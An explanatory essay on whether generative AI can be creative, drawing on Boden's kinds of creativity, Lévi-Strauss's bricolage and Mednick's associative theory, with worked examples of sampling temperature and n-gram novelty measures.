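# Can machine creativity be like human creativity? Bricolage, recombination and association in generative models

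## What creativity means and how generative models produce new work

Generative models are computer programs that train on many examples, usually text or pictures, and produce new examples of the same kind. Language models write stories and proofs, and image models draw pictures from users' descriptions. People disagree about whether any of this is creative. Critics say the models only recombine what people have already made, while others answer that people also create by recombining existing work.

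Critics make this charge in stronger and weaker forms. In January 2023 the artists Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued companies behind image generators. Their *Class Action Complaint* (2023) called the generator Midjourney a "21st-century collage tool". Sarkar reports in *Exploring Perspectives on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Creativity of Knowledge Work* (2023) that such critics regard the output as "randomised plagiarism, remix, or collage". In *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026), Gangloff makes a narrower claim about mathematics. Gangloff argues that current models mostly recombine and search through a library of existing moves, and that if they do nothing else, some kinds of invention are out of their reach however long they run. Gangloff acknowledges that the idea that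 they do nothing else is inferred from the pattern of results so far and has not been proved.

The film-maker Kirby Ferguson takes the other side. His video essay *Everything is a Remix* presents all creative work as copying, transforming and combining, and includes hip hop sampling and rock riffs among its evidence. The University of Cape Town's *Generative AI* (2026), a short essay on the dispute, pairs Ferguson with Kate Crawford, a critic who calls the output of generative models "slop". The two nonetheless agree that culture derives from earlier culture. Crawford objects to the industrial scale of production and to how little anyone cares about the quality of the output.

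Describing a model's output as recombination doesn't settle whether the model is creative, because defenders and critics of machine creativity can both accept that description. The psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, rejects the picture of a model as a store of copied text, yet describes most of what models write as recombinations of patterns learned across many sources. The two sides still have to argue about whether people do anything besides recombining, and whether models recombine in the way that people do. The first question is central for the philosopher Davide Andrea Zappulli, who sides with the critics in *Chinese philosophy exposes the limits of AI creativity*. He grants that if creativity is the combining of ideas one already has, it is a short step to calling language models creative. But he rejects that premise, and holds that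 creativity starts in perception and needs a living body.

### New, valuable, and new to whom

Most psychologists who define creativity say that a creative thing must be both new and valuable, or at least fitting for its purpose. Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger set this out in 2012 in *The Standard Definition of Creativity*, where they call the two requirements originality and effectiveness. Their article remains the most-cited paper in the *Creativity Research Journal*, according to Kim and Runco's *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*. The second requirement rules out things like a random string of letters, which is very probably new but which nobody would call creative. Immanuel Kant had already made this point in 1790, when he remarked that there can be "original nonsense".

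Philosophers are less satisfied with the definition, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) collects their objections. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird argue against the value requirement with the example of an elaborate torture device that kills its victims too quickly. They think the device may be creative even though it is no good even for torture. Other philosophers would add requirements about how the thing came to exist. Maria Kronfeldner requires that the maker did not copy it. Berys Gaut points out that snowflakes can be new and beautiful without being creative, and concludes that a creative thing must be made by an agent.

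Additions of this last kind matter especially for machines, because a requirement on the maker can exclude a program no matter what it produces. The standard definition concerns only the product, and experimenters like it partly because they can measure products. *Creative Priming* (2026), a paper on getting more creative answers from language models, treats originality as "deviation", the distance between an answer and a reference set of answers, and effectiveness as quality. This is workable, but the distance depends on which answers are in the reference set, and an answer far from all of them may still be something a person wrote long ago.

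The British cognitive scientist Margaret Boden drew a now widely used distinction between ideas that are new to the person who has them and the smaller number that are also new in history, meaning that nobody had them before. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Boden imagines a twelve-year-old girl who compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve, without having read *Macbeth*, where Shakespeare had already used the image. The girl's remark is still imaginative, provided that nobody gave her the parts of the comparison. Every idea that is new in history must also be new to the person who has it, so Boden thinks psychologists have to explain how a person arrives at a thought they have never had before.

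Unlike the girl, a language model can seldom be assumed to be unfamiliar with an earlier work. Its training text very likely includes *Macbeth* and many essays about it, so the knitting image would be weak evidence that the model had come up with the idea itself. *Creative Priming* goes further and argues that Boden's distinction between ideas new to their maker and ideas new to everyone is losing its force for language models, because the more human writing a model has absorbed, the fewer ideas remain that would be new to it but already known to other people. This seems about right for published text, but it is less convincing for things people know, or have told one another, without writing them down. Either way, an investigator can partly check whether an idea was new to a model by searching its training data, which is not possible with a poet.

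### Boden's three kinds of creativity

Boden also asked how new ideas come about, and answered that there are three ways.

Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. When Niels Bohr compared the atom to the solar system, for example, he made a new link between two existing ideas. Such a combination surprises us because it is improbable, as when an outsider wins a horse race.

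Exploratory creativity takes place inside what Boden calls a conceptual space, a style of thinking with its own rules, such as the rules of chess or of tonal music. The explorer finds something the rules always allowed but nobody had noticed. Boden's example is Charles Dickens's description of Scrooge as a "squeezing, wrenching, grasping, scraping, clutching, covetous old sinner". English grammar permits any number of adjectives before a noun, and Dickens used seven.

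Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. Nineteenth-century chemists thought organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms before Friedrich Kekulé proposed that benzene was a ring. According to *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009), that change opened up the whole of aromatic chemistry, which chemists then spent many years exploring.

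Boden concedes that the line between exploratory and transformational creativity is blurry. Any change of rule, however trivial, makes something newly possible, and the computer scientist Geraint Wiggins has argued that transformation is itself exploration of a space of rules. Boden counts small tweaks as exploration and leaves the rest to judgement. Some disagreements over whether a machine has "transformed" a field will therefore be about where to draw this line. Boden reckons that the great majority of what professional artists and scientists do is exploratory, and that even Mozart spent most of his time exploring.

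Researchers have applied the scheme to language models. According to *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025), a survey of systems that propose research ideas, methods that recombine existing concepts should produce combinational creativity, and methods that search a space systematically should produce exploratory creativity. Methods that challenge established assumptions might "potentially approach" transformational creativity.

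In 2009 Boden thought combination was the hardest kind of creativity for a computer. A program can put pairs of ideas side by side "till kingdom come", she wrote, but hardly any of the pairs will be interesting, and finding those requires a vast store of knowledge about the world. To see why the *Macbeth* line is apt, a reader has to know that people knit to mend things as well as to make them, and that worry wears a person out. The best program of this kind Boden could cite was JAPE, which made punning riddles ("What do you call a depressed train? A low-comotive"). It used a network of over 30,000 units, with links for relations such as synonym and antonym. JAPE's programmer had to add the spelling, sound and syllable count of the words, and then write rules for what makes each type of joke acceptable. Boden still found its associations limited and rather boring compared with a person's.

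Language models acquire an enormous stock of associations from text, without a programmer entering them one by one. This resolves half of Boden's difficulty. The other half, telling apt combinations from merely odd ones, is not so simply resolved, and understanding where it now arises requires knowing how the models work.

### How a language model writes

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The program first splits the text so far into tokens and replaces each one with an embedding, a list of numbers that is often thousands of entries long. Training adjusts these numbers, and tokens that occur in similar surroundings end up with similar lists, so "violin" lies closer to "cello" than to "gravel". Researchers use the distance between two embeddings as a rough measure of semantic distance, or how far apart two words are in meaning.

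A token starts with the same embedding wherever it occurs, which is no use for a word like "bank". So the network passes the lists through many layers, and in each layer a step that engineers call attention mixes information from the earlier tokens into each token's list, with more weight on the ones that matter for it. If "river" came earlier, the list for "bank" shifts accordingly. After the last layer the network converts the final token's list into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores become probabilities by the formula

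$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, $p_i$ is the probability that it comes next, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that makes the choice more or less random. The sum in the denominator runs over all tokens, so the probabilities add up to 1.

*Dream machine* (2026), a paper on AI and the creative economy, has a convenient opening to try this on: "I heard a dog bark loudly at a". Suppose that only three words could follow, and that the network has given "stranger" a score of 3, "squirrel" a score of 2 and "piano" a score of 0 (the scores are invented, to keep the sums small). At a temperature of 1 the three exponentials are 20.09, 7.39 and 1, which add up to 28.47. At a temperature of 2 every score is halved first, and the exponentials are 4.48, 2.72 and 1, with a sum of 8.20. Dividing each exponential by its sum gives the probabilities:

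| Next word | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| stranger | 3 | 70.5% | 54.7% |
| squirrel | 2 | 25.9% | 33.1% |
| piano | 0 | 3.5% | 12.2% |

The program then picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the procedure for the next token.

Doubling the temperature has made the piano about three and a half times as likely. The ranking stays the same at any positive temperature, because the ratio between two probabilities is $\exp((z_i - z_j)/T)$, which is greater than 1 whenever $z_i$ is greater than $z_j$. As the temperature falls towards zero, "stranger" takes nearly all the probability. As it rises without limit, each word's probability approaches one third. Engineers can also limit which tokens may be drawn. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose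 probabilities add up to at least p.

Settings of this kind explain less of the machine's "creativity" than *Dream machine* claims. A higher temperature makes every unlikely word more probable, whether it is apt or senseless, so it adds only improbability, the first and least interesting of Boden's kinds of surprise. Value has to come partly from the scores, which hold what the network has learned about which words suit which contexts, and partly from whoever or whatever picks among the finished texts.

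The network learns to produce these scores during pretraining. Engineers run it over a large body of text, and at each position the training procedure compares the network's probabilities with the token that came next. The penalty is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave that token. With the scores above, at a temperature of 1, the penalty would be 0.35 if the next word were "stranger" and 3.35 if it were "piano". The procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to make the penalty slightly smaller, and repeats this throughout the text. Lin describes the result as an approximation of the whole distribution of possible continuations, including rare ones, so it is a mistake to think of a model as "the average of the internet". A single answer is one draw from that distribution, and if it is bland, the way it was drawn may be the reason.

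Consensus-style prose may also come from preference training, which most models go through before the public uses them. In a common version, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. Engineers train a second model to predict these judgements, then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly with the second model. Lin stresses that this training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skill, so it can't be removed like a filter on top of a neutral core. It therefore changes the probabilities themselves, before any temperature setting is applied. If raters tend to prefer safe and familiar phrasing, such phrasing becomes more probable. Lin counts this pressure among the usual causes of consensus-style prose, together with low temperatures and uniform instructions to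 the model.

### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Many image generators use another method, diffusion. To train one, engineers add random noise to a picture and have a network estimate the noise they added. They do this with a huge number of pictures and with every amount of noise, from a light speckle to pure static. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure static, has the network estimate the noise in it, removes a little of that noise, and repeats these steps many times until an image is left. An embedding of the user's description steers each step toward an image that fits the description. Different static will usually give a different picture for the same description. The program doesn't look up stored pictures and paste pieces of them together, so "collage" is wrong as a literal account of the mechanism, although a model can still reproduce a training picture almost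 exactly. Chutaux (2026), in *Creativity in AI as Emergence from Domain-Limited Generative Models*, describes what image models do as stylistic blending and structural recomposition, and argues that this leaves out the historical and cultural world that gives a creative act its meaning.

### The steps of creative work

People and models might be alike in one part of creative work and quite different in another, so it helps to consider the parts separately. A maker first needs materials. For a person these are memories and whatever is at hand (the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss called making things from such leftovers bricolage), and for a model they are the patterns training left in its weights, plus the text of the request. The next step is association, moving from one idea to another, which people do through links in memory and a language model does through embeddings and attention.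 Combination puts the associated ideas together into one thing. Selection discards most of the results, and a person may do this step even when a machine did the rest. The last step, inventing new concepts, is the rarest. Kekulé's ring is an example of it, and most of Gangloff's doubts about machines concern this step.

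## Bricolage: working from a stock of existing materials

In French, a *bricoleur* is someone who does odd jobs and repairs with whatever is to hand. Lévi-Strauss argued in *La Pensée sauvage* (1962, translated as *The Savage Mind*) that myth-makers work the same way, building from a mixed and limited collection of leftovers, and that the results can be brilliant. Critics who call a model's output a collage or a remix have a similar process in mind, but don't share his admiration for it. His account is detailed enough to compare with a language model feature by feature.

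### The handyman and the engineer

Lévi-Strauss contrasts the bricoleur with the engineer, who obtains raw materials and tools to suit each project. The bricoleur has to make do with a closed collection of things he already has, which bear no relation to the current job. He built up the collection by chance, keeping things he found or salvaged from his earlier work because they might be useful some day.

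The pieces in such a collection are half specialised. Lévi-Strauss gives the example of a cube of oak, which the bricoleur could use as a wedge to make up for an inadequate plank of fir, or as a pedestal, which would show the grain and polish of the old wood. He couldn't use it for just anything, because its first use and later alterations gave it a particular shape. Lévi-Strauss calls such pieces "pre-constrained". He compares them to the elements of a myth, which come from language and so already have meanings that limit what a storyteller can do with them.

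The bricoleur starts a new job by looking back over the collection and considering what each thing in it could be made to do. Lévi-Strauss describes this as a kind of dialogue with the materials. Every choice affects the others (if an oak cube becomes a wedge, something else has to be the pedestal), so the finished object is a compromise between the project and the stock, and never quite matches the maker's vague first idea. The choices also reveal the maker's character and life. Lévi-Strauss writes that the bricoleur always puts something of himself into his project, even if he never completes it.

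Lévi-Strauss points out that the engineer also begins with an inventory, the theories and techniques of the time, which restrict the possible solutions. But the engineer tries to get beyond those limits, while the bricoleur stays inside them, willingly or not. In Lévi-Strauss's vocabulary, the engineer works with concepts, which can open up the set of available materials, and the bricoleur works with signs, which can only reorganise it. This is close to Boden's later distinction between transforming a set of rules and exploring within it, although Lévi-Strauss considered bricolage and engineering equally valid and denied that they were stages in the growth of knowledge.

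Lévi-Strauss placed artists between the scientist and the bricoleur. *Digital Bricolage*, a chapter on computer art, discusses one of his examples, the lace collar in François Clouet's portrait of Elizabeth of Austria. A scientist who wanted lace would build a loom, whereas Clouet combined the look, form and meaning of one particular collar in a picture. Lévi-Strauss then considered a club carved by the Tlingit people of the north-west coast of America. The monster on it was not based on any occasion when the carver had seen one. He conceded that his account of Clouet had described only one local and historical kind of art.

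### Does anyone start from nothing?

The philosopher Jacques Derrida doubted that the engineer exists. In a passage that *Digital Bricolage* quotes, he takes bricolage to mean having to borrow one's concepts from an inherited text, and concludes that "every discourse is bricoleur". An engineer who borrowed nothing would have to construct an entire language, including its syntax and vocabulary. Derrida calls such a person a "theological idea", presumably because only a god could create in that way.

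If Derrida is right, people cannot dismiss a language model merely because it got its words and ideas from others. But in lines from *Of Grammatology* reproduced in the Office of Uncertainty Research's *Statement 47*, he adds that "all bricolages are not equally worthwhile" and that bricolage can still be criticized. His argument is strongest against an engineer who inherits nothing, and Lévi-Strauss's engineer inherits a great deal. Kekulé, for example, took over the chemistry of his day and changed one of its assumptions, so the weaker version of the contrast between bricoleur and engineer still holds despite Derrida's reply.

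In *Evolution and Tinkering*, the biologist François Jacob (1977) drew on Lévi-Strauss to argue that natural selection works like a tinkerer who doesn't know what he is going to produce. He warned that selection has no real analogy in human behaviour and offered the comparison as something to play with. Just as a tinkerer makes a radio cabinet out of a broken chair, evolution made wings out of legs and lungs out of part of the gullet. Jacob describes how certain freshwater fish in stagnant pools took to swallowing air and absorbing oxygen through the wall of the oesophagus. A larger surface absorbed more oxygen, which gave an advantage, and pouches formed in the wall and enlarged into lungs over many generations.

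Jacob finds the same thing in molecules. When a gene is duplicated, one copy can keep doing the old job while the other accumulates mutations and occasionally comes to do something useful. "To create is to recombine", he writes. This seriously challenges the view that machines can't be creative because they are "only recombining", since a process with no plan or understanding made eyes and brains out of old parts. But Jacob's tinkering involves more than rearrangement. The oesophagus changed as it became a lung, while Lévi-Strauss's oak cube is still an oak cube when the job is finished. Jacob also credits natural selection with turning chance variations into working organs over millions of generations. A language model can easily vary its output, but something else has to select from it.

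People's inventions are often recombinations too, and Jacob opens with two examples. Sixteenth-century zoology books contain dogs with fish heads and men with chicken legs. Aliens in modern science fiction walk upright, are plainly mammals, and differ from us mainly in size and number of eyes. He takes both as evidence that a culture limits what its members can imagine.

According to the encyclopedia article *Bricolage*, the anthropologist Tim Ingold objected in 2007 that bricolage treats creativity as the rearrangement of stable elements, when in life the elements themselves keep emerging and changing. In *The textility of making*, Ingold (2009) describes a kitchen where mixing produces new materials, which the cook then mixes again. He and his students once made kites indoors and thought they were assembling objects from parts. When they took them outside, the kites spun and dived in the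 wind, and he concluded that they had never been finished assemblies. In *Not Yet and Already There*, Ingold borrows terms from the philosopher Henri Bergson to make the general claim that what comes next "cannot be factored into any multiple or combination of that which preceded it".

Part of this disagreement is about the word "creativity". Ingold and Hallam, in *Creativity and Cultural Improvisation* (2007), locate creativity in the process of making, whether or not the result is new. They consider builders creative because turning an architect's drawing into a house takes improvisation, and they count careful copying as creative too. Someone who uses the standard definition, which requires novelty, can accept their account of builders but describe the improvising as skill rather than creativity. Their objection is harder to avoid when the question is how novelty comes about, because an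 inventory of the parts leaves out what happens to them during the work.

### Is a language model a bricoleur?

The comparison holds up well for the first feature, the closed stock. After training, a model has only its fixed weights and whatever text it receives. Most of the training text comes from the web, where people wrote it for other purposes, and very little of it relates to the next user's request. But companies also filter the text and add examples made for training, so the stock is less accidental than a bricoleur's and is partly chosen for a purpose, as an engineer's materials are.

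A model that can search the web can add to its stock, and may find a page written yesterday. It searches for what the present task needs, which sounds more like the engineer ordering parts, but most of what it finds is still something people have already written. Lévi-Strauss wrote that one might be tempted to say that the engineer questions the universe, while the bricoleur addresses himself to "a collection of residues of human works". By that test, a model searching the web is closer to the bricoleur. A model that writes and runs a program, or gets the results of an experiment, differs because it may receive an answer that nobody has written down before.

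The stock is also enormous. Meta trained its Llama 3 models of 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens, or very roughly 11 trillion words. Someone who read 250 words a minute for sixteen hours a day would read about 7 billion words in eighty years, so the training text amounts to more than a thousand lifetimes of reading. A person's stock also includes much besides reading, such as the feel of wet clay or the memory of a funeral. But Lévi-Strauss's bricoleur is inventive largely because he has few materials and must use objects unsuited to the job. A model trained on ten thousand wedding speeches doesn't need to improvise in this way when someone asks for another.

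The comparison between a bricoleur and a language model is weakest on whether the materials remain separate pieces. A bricoleur can pick up the oak cube and put it back, and Lévi-Strauss says the finished work differs from the collection only in how the parts are arranged. A model's weights don't hold its training text as separate pieces, because training on every passage adjusted the same weights. Only the tokens in its vocabulary remain separate and reusable, so a model's story rearranges existing pieces in the same sense that every English sentence rearranges existing words. However, models can store some passages well enough to reproduce them word for word, which is the subject of several copyright cases, and some image models come closer to the bricoleur by building new pictures from patches of old ones. Most of what a language model reuses, though, is patterns, such as how an obituary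 goes or what tends to follow "on the other hand". Ingold's complaint that bricolage assumes the elements stay the same throughout therefore applies less to a language model than to the bricoleur.

Lévi-Strauss's idea that the bricoleur's pieces are pre-constrained fits language models very well, perhaps better than it fits wood, since past usage determines which tokens a model is likely to put together. He had taken the idea from language. In 1962 he also compared the bricoleur's materials to the codes that merchants once used in their messages, which condensed the past experience of a trade and made new situations easy to deal with, provided that they belonged to the same class as the old ones. Machine-learning researchers similarly hope that a trained model will handle new cases of the kinds it was trained on, and they expect it to fail on other kinds.

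A model has something like the bricoleur's dialogue with the materials, though a limited one. Each token it adds changes the probabilities of every later token, so an odd word in the first line can change the direction of the whole poem. In a single pass, however, the model cannot go back and change that word. Sherry Turkle, quoted in *Bricolage*, compares the bricoleur to a painter "who stands back between brushstrokes, looks at the canvas", and only then decides what to do. Models that write working notes and revise their drafts come closer to this than the models of a few years ago.

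Even then, they are revising text. Ingold's woodcutter brings the axe down so that it enters the grain and follows a line formed as the tree grew, and no two strokes of a carpenter's saw are quite alike because the carpenter keeps correcting for what he feels. Ingold contrasts them with the rotary cutter, which carries out settings fixed in advance and does not respond to what happens while it turns. A language model falls between the carpenter and the cutter. Its next step depends on what it has just produced, unlike the cutter's, but a sentence resists it only by being improbable. Code is an exception, since a program with a mistake fails when someone runs it.

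The last feature is the maker's own history. Lévi-Strauss's bricoleur collected his pieces over a lifetime, so his work reflects who he is. A model acquires its collection all at once, from millions of strangers. Using the model doesn't change its weights, so by default it keeps nothing from one job for the next, although developers can train it further or let it keep notes. Some of its output also ends up on the web and enters the training text of later models. Preference training gives many models a recognisable manner, but that manner reflects what raters liked rather than anything the model lived through. A user who tries forty versions of a prompt and keeps one may put more of themselves into the result than the model does.

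### Tradition by machine

Lévi-Strauss wrote that the odds and ends from which people build myths are fossil evidence of the history of "an individual or a society". A model has very little individual history but a great deal of social history. In a March 2026 talk, the statistician Cosma Shalizi based a general account of generative AI on roughly this point.

Shalizi (2026), in *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, argues that generative AI is a form of information retrieval and synthesis, and that it generates text by formula. He adds that a good deal of human culture is formulaic too, "and that is OK". Since formulas are traditions, he concludes that generative AI is tradition made mechanical, or a kind of prosthesis for tradition. To support the claim about retrieval and synthesis, he draws on a 2023 study by Roger Grosse and colleagues, who estimated which training passages had most influenced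 particular outputs of a model. He identifies one of the passages as coming from *2010: Odyssey Two*, Arthur C. Clarke's sequel to the story of the computer HAL.

As a human example, Shalizi cites Albert Lord's *The Singer of Tales*, a study of epic singers in Yugoslavia who composed very long poems as they performed them. They could do this because they had learned many phrases that fitted the metre, along with standard scenes such as the arming of the hero. They are still regarded as artists, even though they relied on this stock of material. Shalizi also cites Vladimir Propp's analysis of Russian folktales, which found the same few dozen events recurring in nearly the same order.

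Shalizi also quotes the historian Jacques Barzun, who distinguished intelligence, which belongs to a person and dies with them, from intellect. Intellect is "the capitalized and communal form of live intelligence", stored in habits, signs and chains of reasoning that others can use without working them out again. Inventing the alphabet took many acts of intelligence, and now children learn it. Intellect, on Barzun's account, neither implies intelligence nor rules it out, so one can agree with Shalizi that a model is a device for using the common stock without deciding whether it has any intelligence of its own.

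"Retrieval" is the step most open to challenge. A search engine returns a document, but a model usually has none to return, for the reasons given above about weights. The argument therefore depends largely on "synthesis", which can cover anything from joining two sentences to working out a new proof. Ingold and Hallam would also object to the last step. They hold that a tradition continues because people keep regenerating it, much as a house stays up because someone keeps repairing it. A machine could supply the formulas without regenerating the tradition, and would then depend on people to keep the tradition alive.

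Shalizi's second and third steps suggest that if models write by formula more than people do, their text should contain more word sequences that already exist elsewhere. Researchers can count these sequences.

### Counting reused word sequences

The usual measure of this is n-gram novelty. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words (or tokens), and the novelty of a text is the share of its n-grams that do not occur anywhere in a reference collection:

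$$\text{novelty}_n = \frac{\text{number of } n\text{-grams in the text that are absent from the collection}}{\text{number of } n\text{-grams in the text}}$$

Suppose the whole collection consists of two lines, "The old dog slept by the fire" and "The cat sat by the door", and a model writes "The old cat slept by the door."

| n | n-grams in the sentence | Absent from the collection | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
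| 1 | 7 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 6 | 2 ("old cat", "cat slept") | 33% |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 100% |

Every word already appears in the collection, but none of the four-word sequences do. Longer sequences are more likely to be new, because any sequence that contains a new one must itself be new. A single figure for how much a text copies therefore means little without the sequence length and the collection used for comparison.

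In *How Much Do Language Models Copy from Their Training Data?* (2021), R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues made one of the first careful comparisons of novelty in model and human writing. They used a set of tests called RAVEN to compare text from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and three smaller models with human-written text kept out of training. The models' text was clearly less novel than the human text in short sequences of words, but as novel or more so in larger structures, such as the overall grammatical shape of a sentence. The models occasionally copied very long passages from their training data, some of more than 1,000 words. GPT-2's new text was usually grammatical but fairly often made no sense, for instance because it contradicted itself.

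William Merrill, Noah Smith and Yanai Elazar found a different pattern in 2024, in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*. Rusty-DAWG, a search tool adapted from methods for indexing genomes, can look up a sequence of any length in a huge collection without slowing down as the collection grows. They applied it to the Pythia models, whose training data is public. The models' text was less novel than human text for sequences of more than four tokens, and more novel for shorter ones. Text was less novel when it came from larger models or when sampling settings excluded unlikely tokens. Differences in model size and sampling may explain part of the conflict with RAVEN. The models in both studies were far weaker than current ones, so the figures are best treated as historical results.

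*AI as Humanity's Salieri* (Lu et al., 2024) compares human and model writing with a Creativity Index, based on how much of a text can be reconstructed from snippets already on the web. For each snippet length L in a range, the index takes the share of words that are not in any matching snippet of at least L words, then adds up these shares. In the toy example with L = 3, the matches "slept by the" and "by the door" cover four of the seven words, which leaves three, or 43%. The real index uses longer snippets, and a second version also accepts near matches in which a few words differ. Professional authors scored on average 66% higher than the language models. Preference training lowered the models' scores by about 30%, which supports Lin's view that such training is one source of consensus-style prose.

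Other studies have looked for reuse at different scales. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni et al., 2024) tested chat models on ordinary tasks, such as writing a letter or a tutorial, without trying to provoke copying. For some kinds of task, up to 15% of the output consisted of longer strings that also appear on the internet, far more than in human writing on the same tasks. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (Shaib et al., 2024) compared sequences of parts of speech rather than words. About 76% of the recurring patterns in the models' text also occurred in training data, against 35% for human-written text. An n-gram count would miss this kind of reuse, which one would expect from a system that stores patterns rather than pieces of text.

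Together, these results support Shalizi's description of the models as formulaic and suggest that the models tested were more formulaic than professional writers. But n-gram novelty measures something close to Boden's newness to the maker when researchers compare a model's output with its own training text, and newness in history when they compare a novelist's work with the web, of which the novelist has read only a tiny part. A phrase the novelist lifted from an out-of-print book would count as new, and one she thought of herself might count as reused. The developers of most leading models also don't publish their training data, so researchers substitute a public collection, and a sequence that looks new may have come from a text they cannot see.

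### Do new word sequences make for creative writing?

In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), Arkadiy Saakyan and colleagues tested n-gram novelty against the judgement of experts. They had 26 expert writers closely read passages by people and by models and mark expressions in them, producing more than 7,500 annotations. An expression counted as creative if it was novel, made sense in itself, and suited its context. This is the standard definition of creativity, with its second requirement split into the last two conditions.

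Expressions with higher n-gram novelty were more likely to be creative by this test, but the experts judged only about 9% of the expressions in the top quarter for n-gram novelty to be creative. Creative expressions are presumably rare in any text, so n-gram novelty can still be a useful hint even if it is not a good detector. A more important result for comparing people with machines is that expressions with higher n-gram novelty were less likely to suit their context in text from open models, but not in human writing. Unfamiliar wording was more often a mistake in these models' text than in human writing, where there is usually a reason for it. In a smaller test, leading commercial models also produced creative expressions less often than people did.

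One response is to build quality into the score. Vishakh Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output*, take the share of n-grams that are absent from the training data and a rating of quality, both between 0 and 1, and compute their harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{2 \times \text{originality} \times \text{quality}}{\text{originality} + \text{quality}}$$

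A text with an originality of 0.9 and a quality of 0.1 gets a combined score of only 0.18, so gibberish can't do well. The researchers had models with public training data finish stories, write poems and find unusual uses for tools. Some models that had only been pretrained scored below human text from the internet. Larger models and models with further training scored higher, mostly because their quality improved. Lu and colleagues found that preference training makes wording less original. Both findings can be true, since a model can use more familiar phrases and still write a better story.

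None of these scores measures whether the ideas in a text are new. "Sleep darns the frayed cuff of worry" shares no two consecutive words with the line in *Macbeth*, but it reuses Shakespeare's image, and a model that produced it would receive the highest novelty score when compared with the play. Matching by meaning instead of spelling would catch this example, but would have more trouble detecting a borrowed plot or an argument moved from economics to biology.

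Conversely, a work made from reused material can be original, which is just as easy to overlook. Mathematicians write in stock phrases ("let n be the smallest such number"), yet a proof made almost entirely of them can contain a new argument. In an extreme case from art, Marcel Duchamp presented a snow shovel in 1915 as a work called *In Advance of the Broken Arm*, which *Digital Bricolage* describes as reducing a composition to a single found object. Measuring originality by the amount of reused material would give the shovel a score of zero, although Duchamp's choice of it was one of the more original acts in twentieth-century art. Recognizing this requires knowing what artists had done before, which a count of matching pieces leaves out.

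## Association: how people and language models move from one idea to another

The title of Duchamp's snow shovel leads from the shovel to ice, then to a fall and a broken arm. Each step is an association, a move from one idea to another linked to it in memory. Psychologists have long suspected that creative people differ from others partly in which associations come easily to them. Language models also learn which words go together, and researchers now give them the association tests that psychologists designed for people.

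### Steep and flat lists of associates

In 1962 the psychologist Sarnoff Mednick proposed that creative thinking consists of forming associated elements into new combinations that are useful or meet some requirement. He considered the result more creative when the elements were more remote from one another. He attributed differences in creativity between people to their associative hierarchies. A person's associative hierarchy for a word is the list of ideas it brings to mind, ordered by strength of association. In a steep hierarchy, one or two conventional associates are much stronger than the rest. In a flat hierarchy, they are only somewhat stronger, so remote associates can still come to mind.

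The table below gives two hierarchies for the word "table". The percentages are invented and represent the chance that each associate comes to mind first.

| Associate of "table" | Steep hierarchy | Flat hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| chair | 64% | 36.4% |
| food | 16% | 18.2% |
| leg | 9% | 13.6% |
| wood | 4% | 9.1% |
| cloth | 4% | 9.1% |
| contents | 1% | 4.5% |
| multiplication | 1% | 4.5% |
| altar | 1% | 4.5% |

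For someone with the steep hierarchy, the first word to come to mind is one of the last three only 3% of the time, compared with about 14% for someone with the flat one. Over five independent tries, the chance of reaching at least one of those words is 14% with the steep hierarchy and 52% with the flat one. People's tries are not independent, though, because they avoid repeating themselves. Mednick expected a person with a steep hierarchy to answer quickly at first and soon run out, and a person with a flat one to start more slowly and keep going.

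He also used the theory to build the Remote Associates Test, in which people get three words, such as "cottage", "swiss" and "cake", and try to find one word that goes with all of them (here "cheese").

A language model's next-token probabilities form the same sort of list. If the steep column came from a model at a temperature of 1, the flat column is exactly what the model would give at a temperature of 2, because doubling the temperature takes the square root of every probability and rescales them to total 100%. But raising the temperature flattens all of a model's lists at once without changing their order, whereas people's lists also differ in order. A vicar's daughter might think of "altar" before "food". Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* that Mednick thought a person with a steep hierarchy could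 still be creative if their strongest associates were unusual.

Reaching remote ideas may also require holding back the obvious ones. Honghua Chen and Nai Ding, in *Probing the Creativity of Large Language Models* (2023), contrast people, who can deliberately suppress common words, with a model that draws each word by probability. That contrast has since weakened, because a model that writes working notes can list the obvious answers and then reject them.

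### Memory as a network

Each of Mednick's hierarchies describes the associations of a single word. More recently, psychologists including Yoed Kenett, Roger Beaty and Mathias Benedek have described semantic memory (general knowledge of words and concepts, not memories of events) as a network that people search for ideas. Each concept is a node, and a link joins two concepts that tend to bring each other to mind. Researchers estimate the links from simple tasks, such as naming as many animals as possible in a minute.

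A few standard measures describe the shape of a network of linked words. To illustrate them, suppose a very small network contains the words cat, dog, wolf, moon and tide, and the links cat–dog, cat–wolf, dog–wolf, wolf–moon and moon–tide.

Average path length is the mean number of steps on the shortest route between two words. Going from "cat" to "tide" takes three steps, and the average over all ten pairs is 1.7. If someone also links "cat" directly to "tide", perhaps because both come and go, the average drops to 1.4. The new link also shortens the route from "dog" to "tide" from three steps to two.

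A word's clustering coefficient is the share of possible links between its neighbours that actually exist. "Wolf" has three neighbours in the original network, and only one of the three possible links between them exists (cat–dog), so its coefficient is one third. The network's coefficient is the average over all its words.

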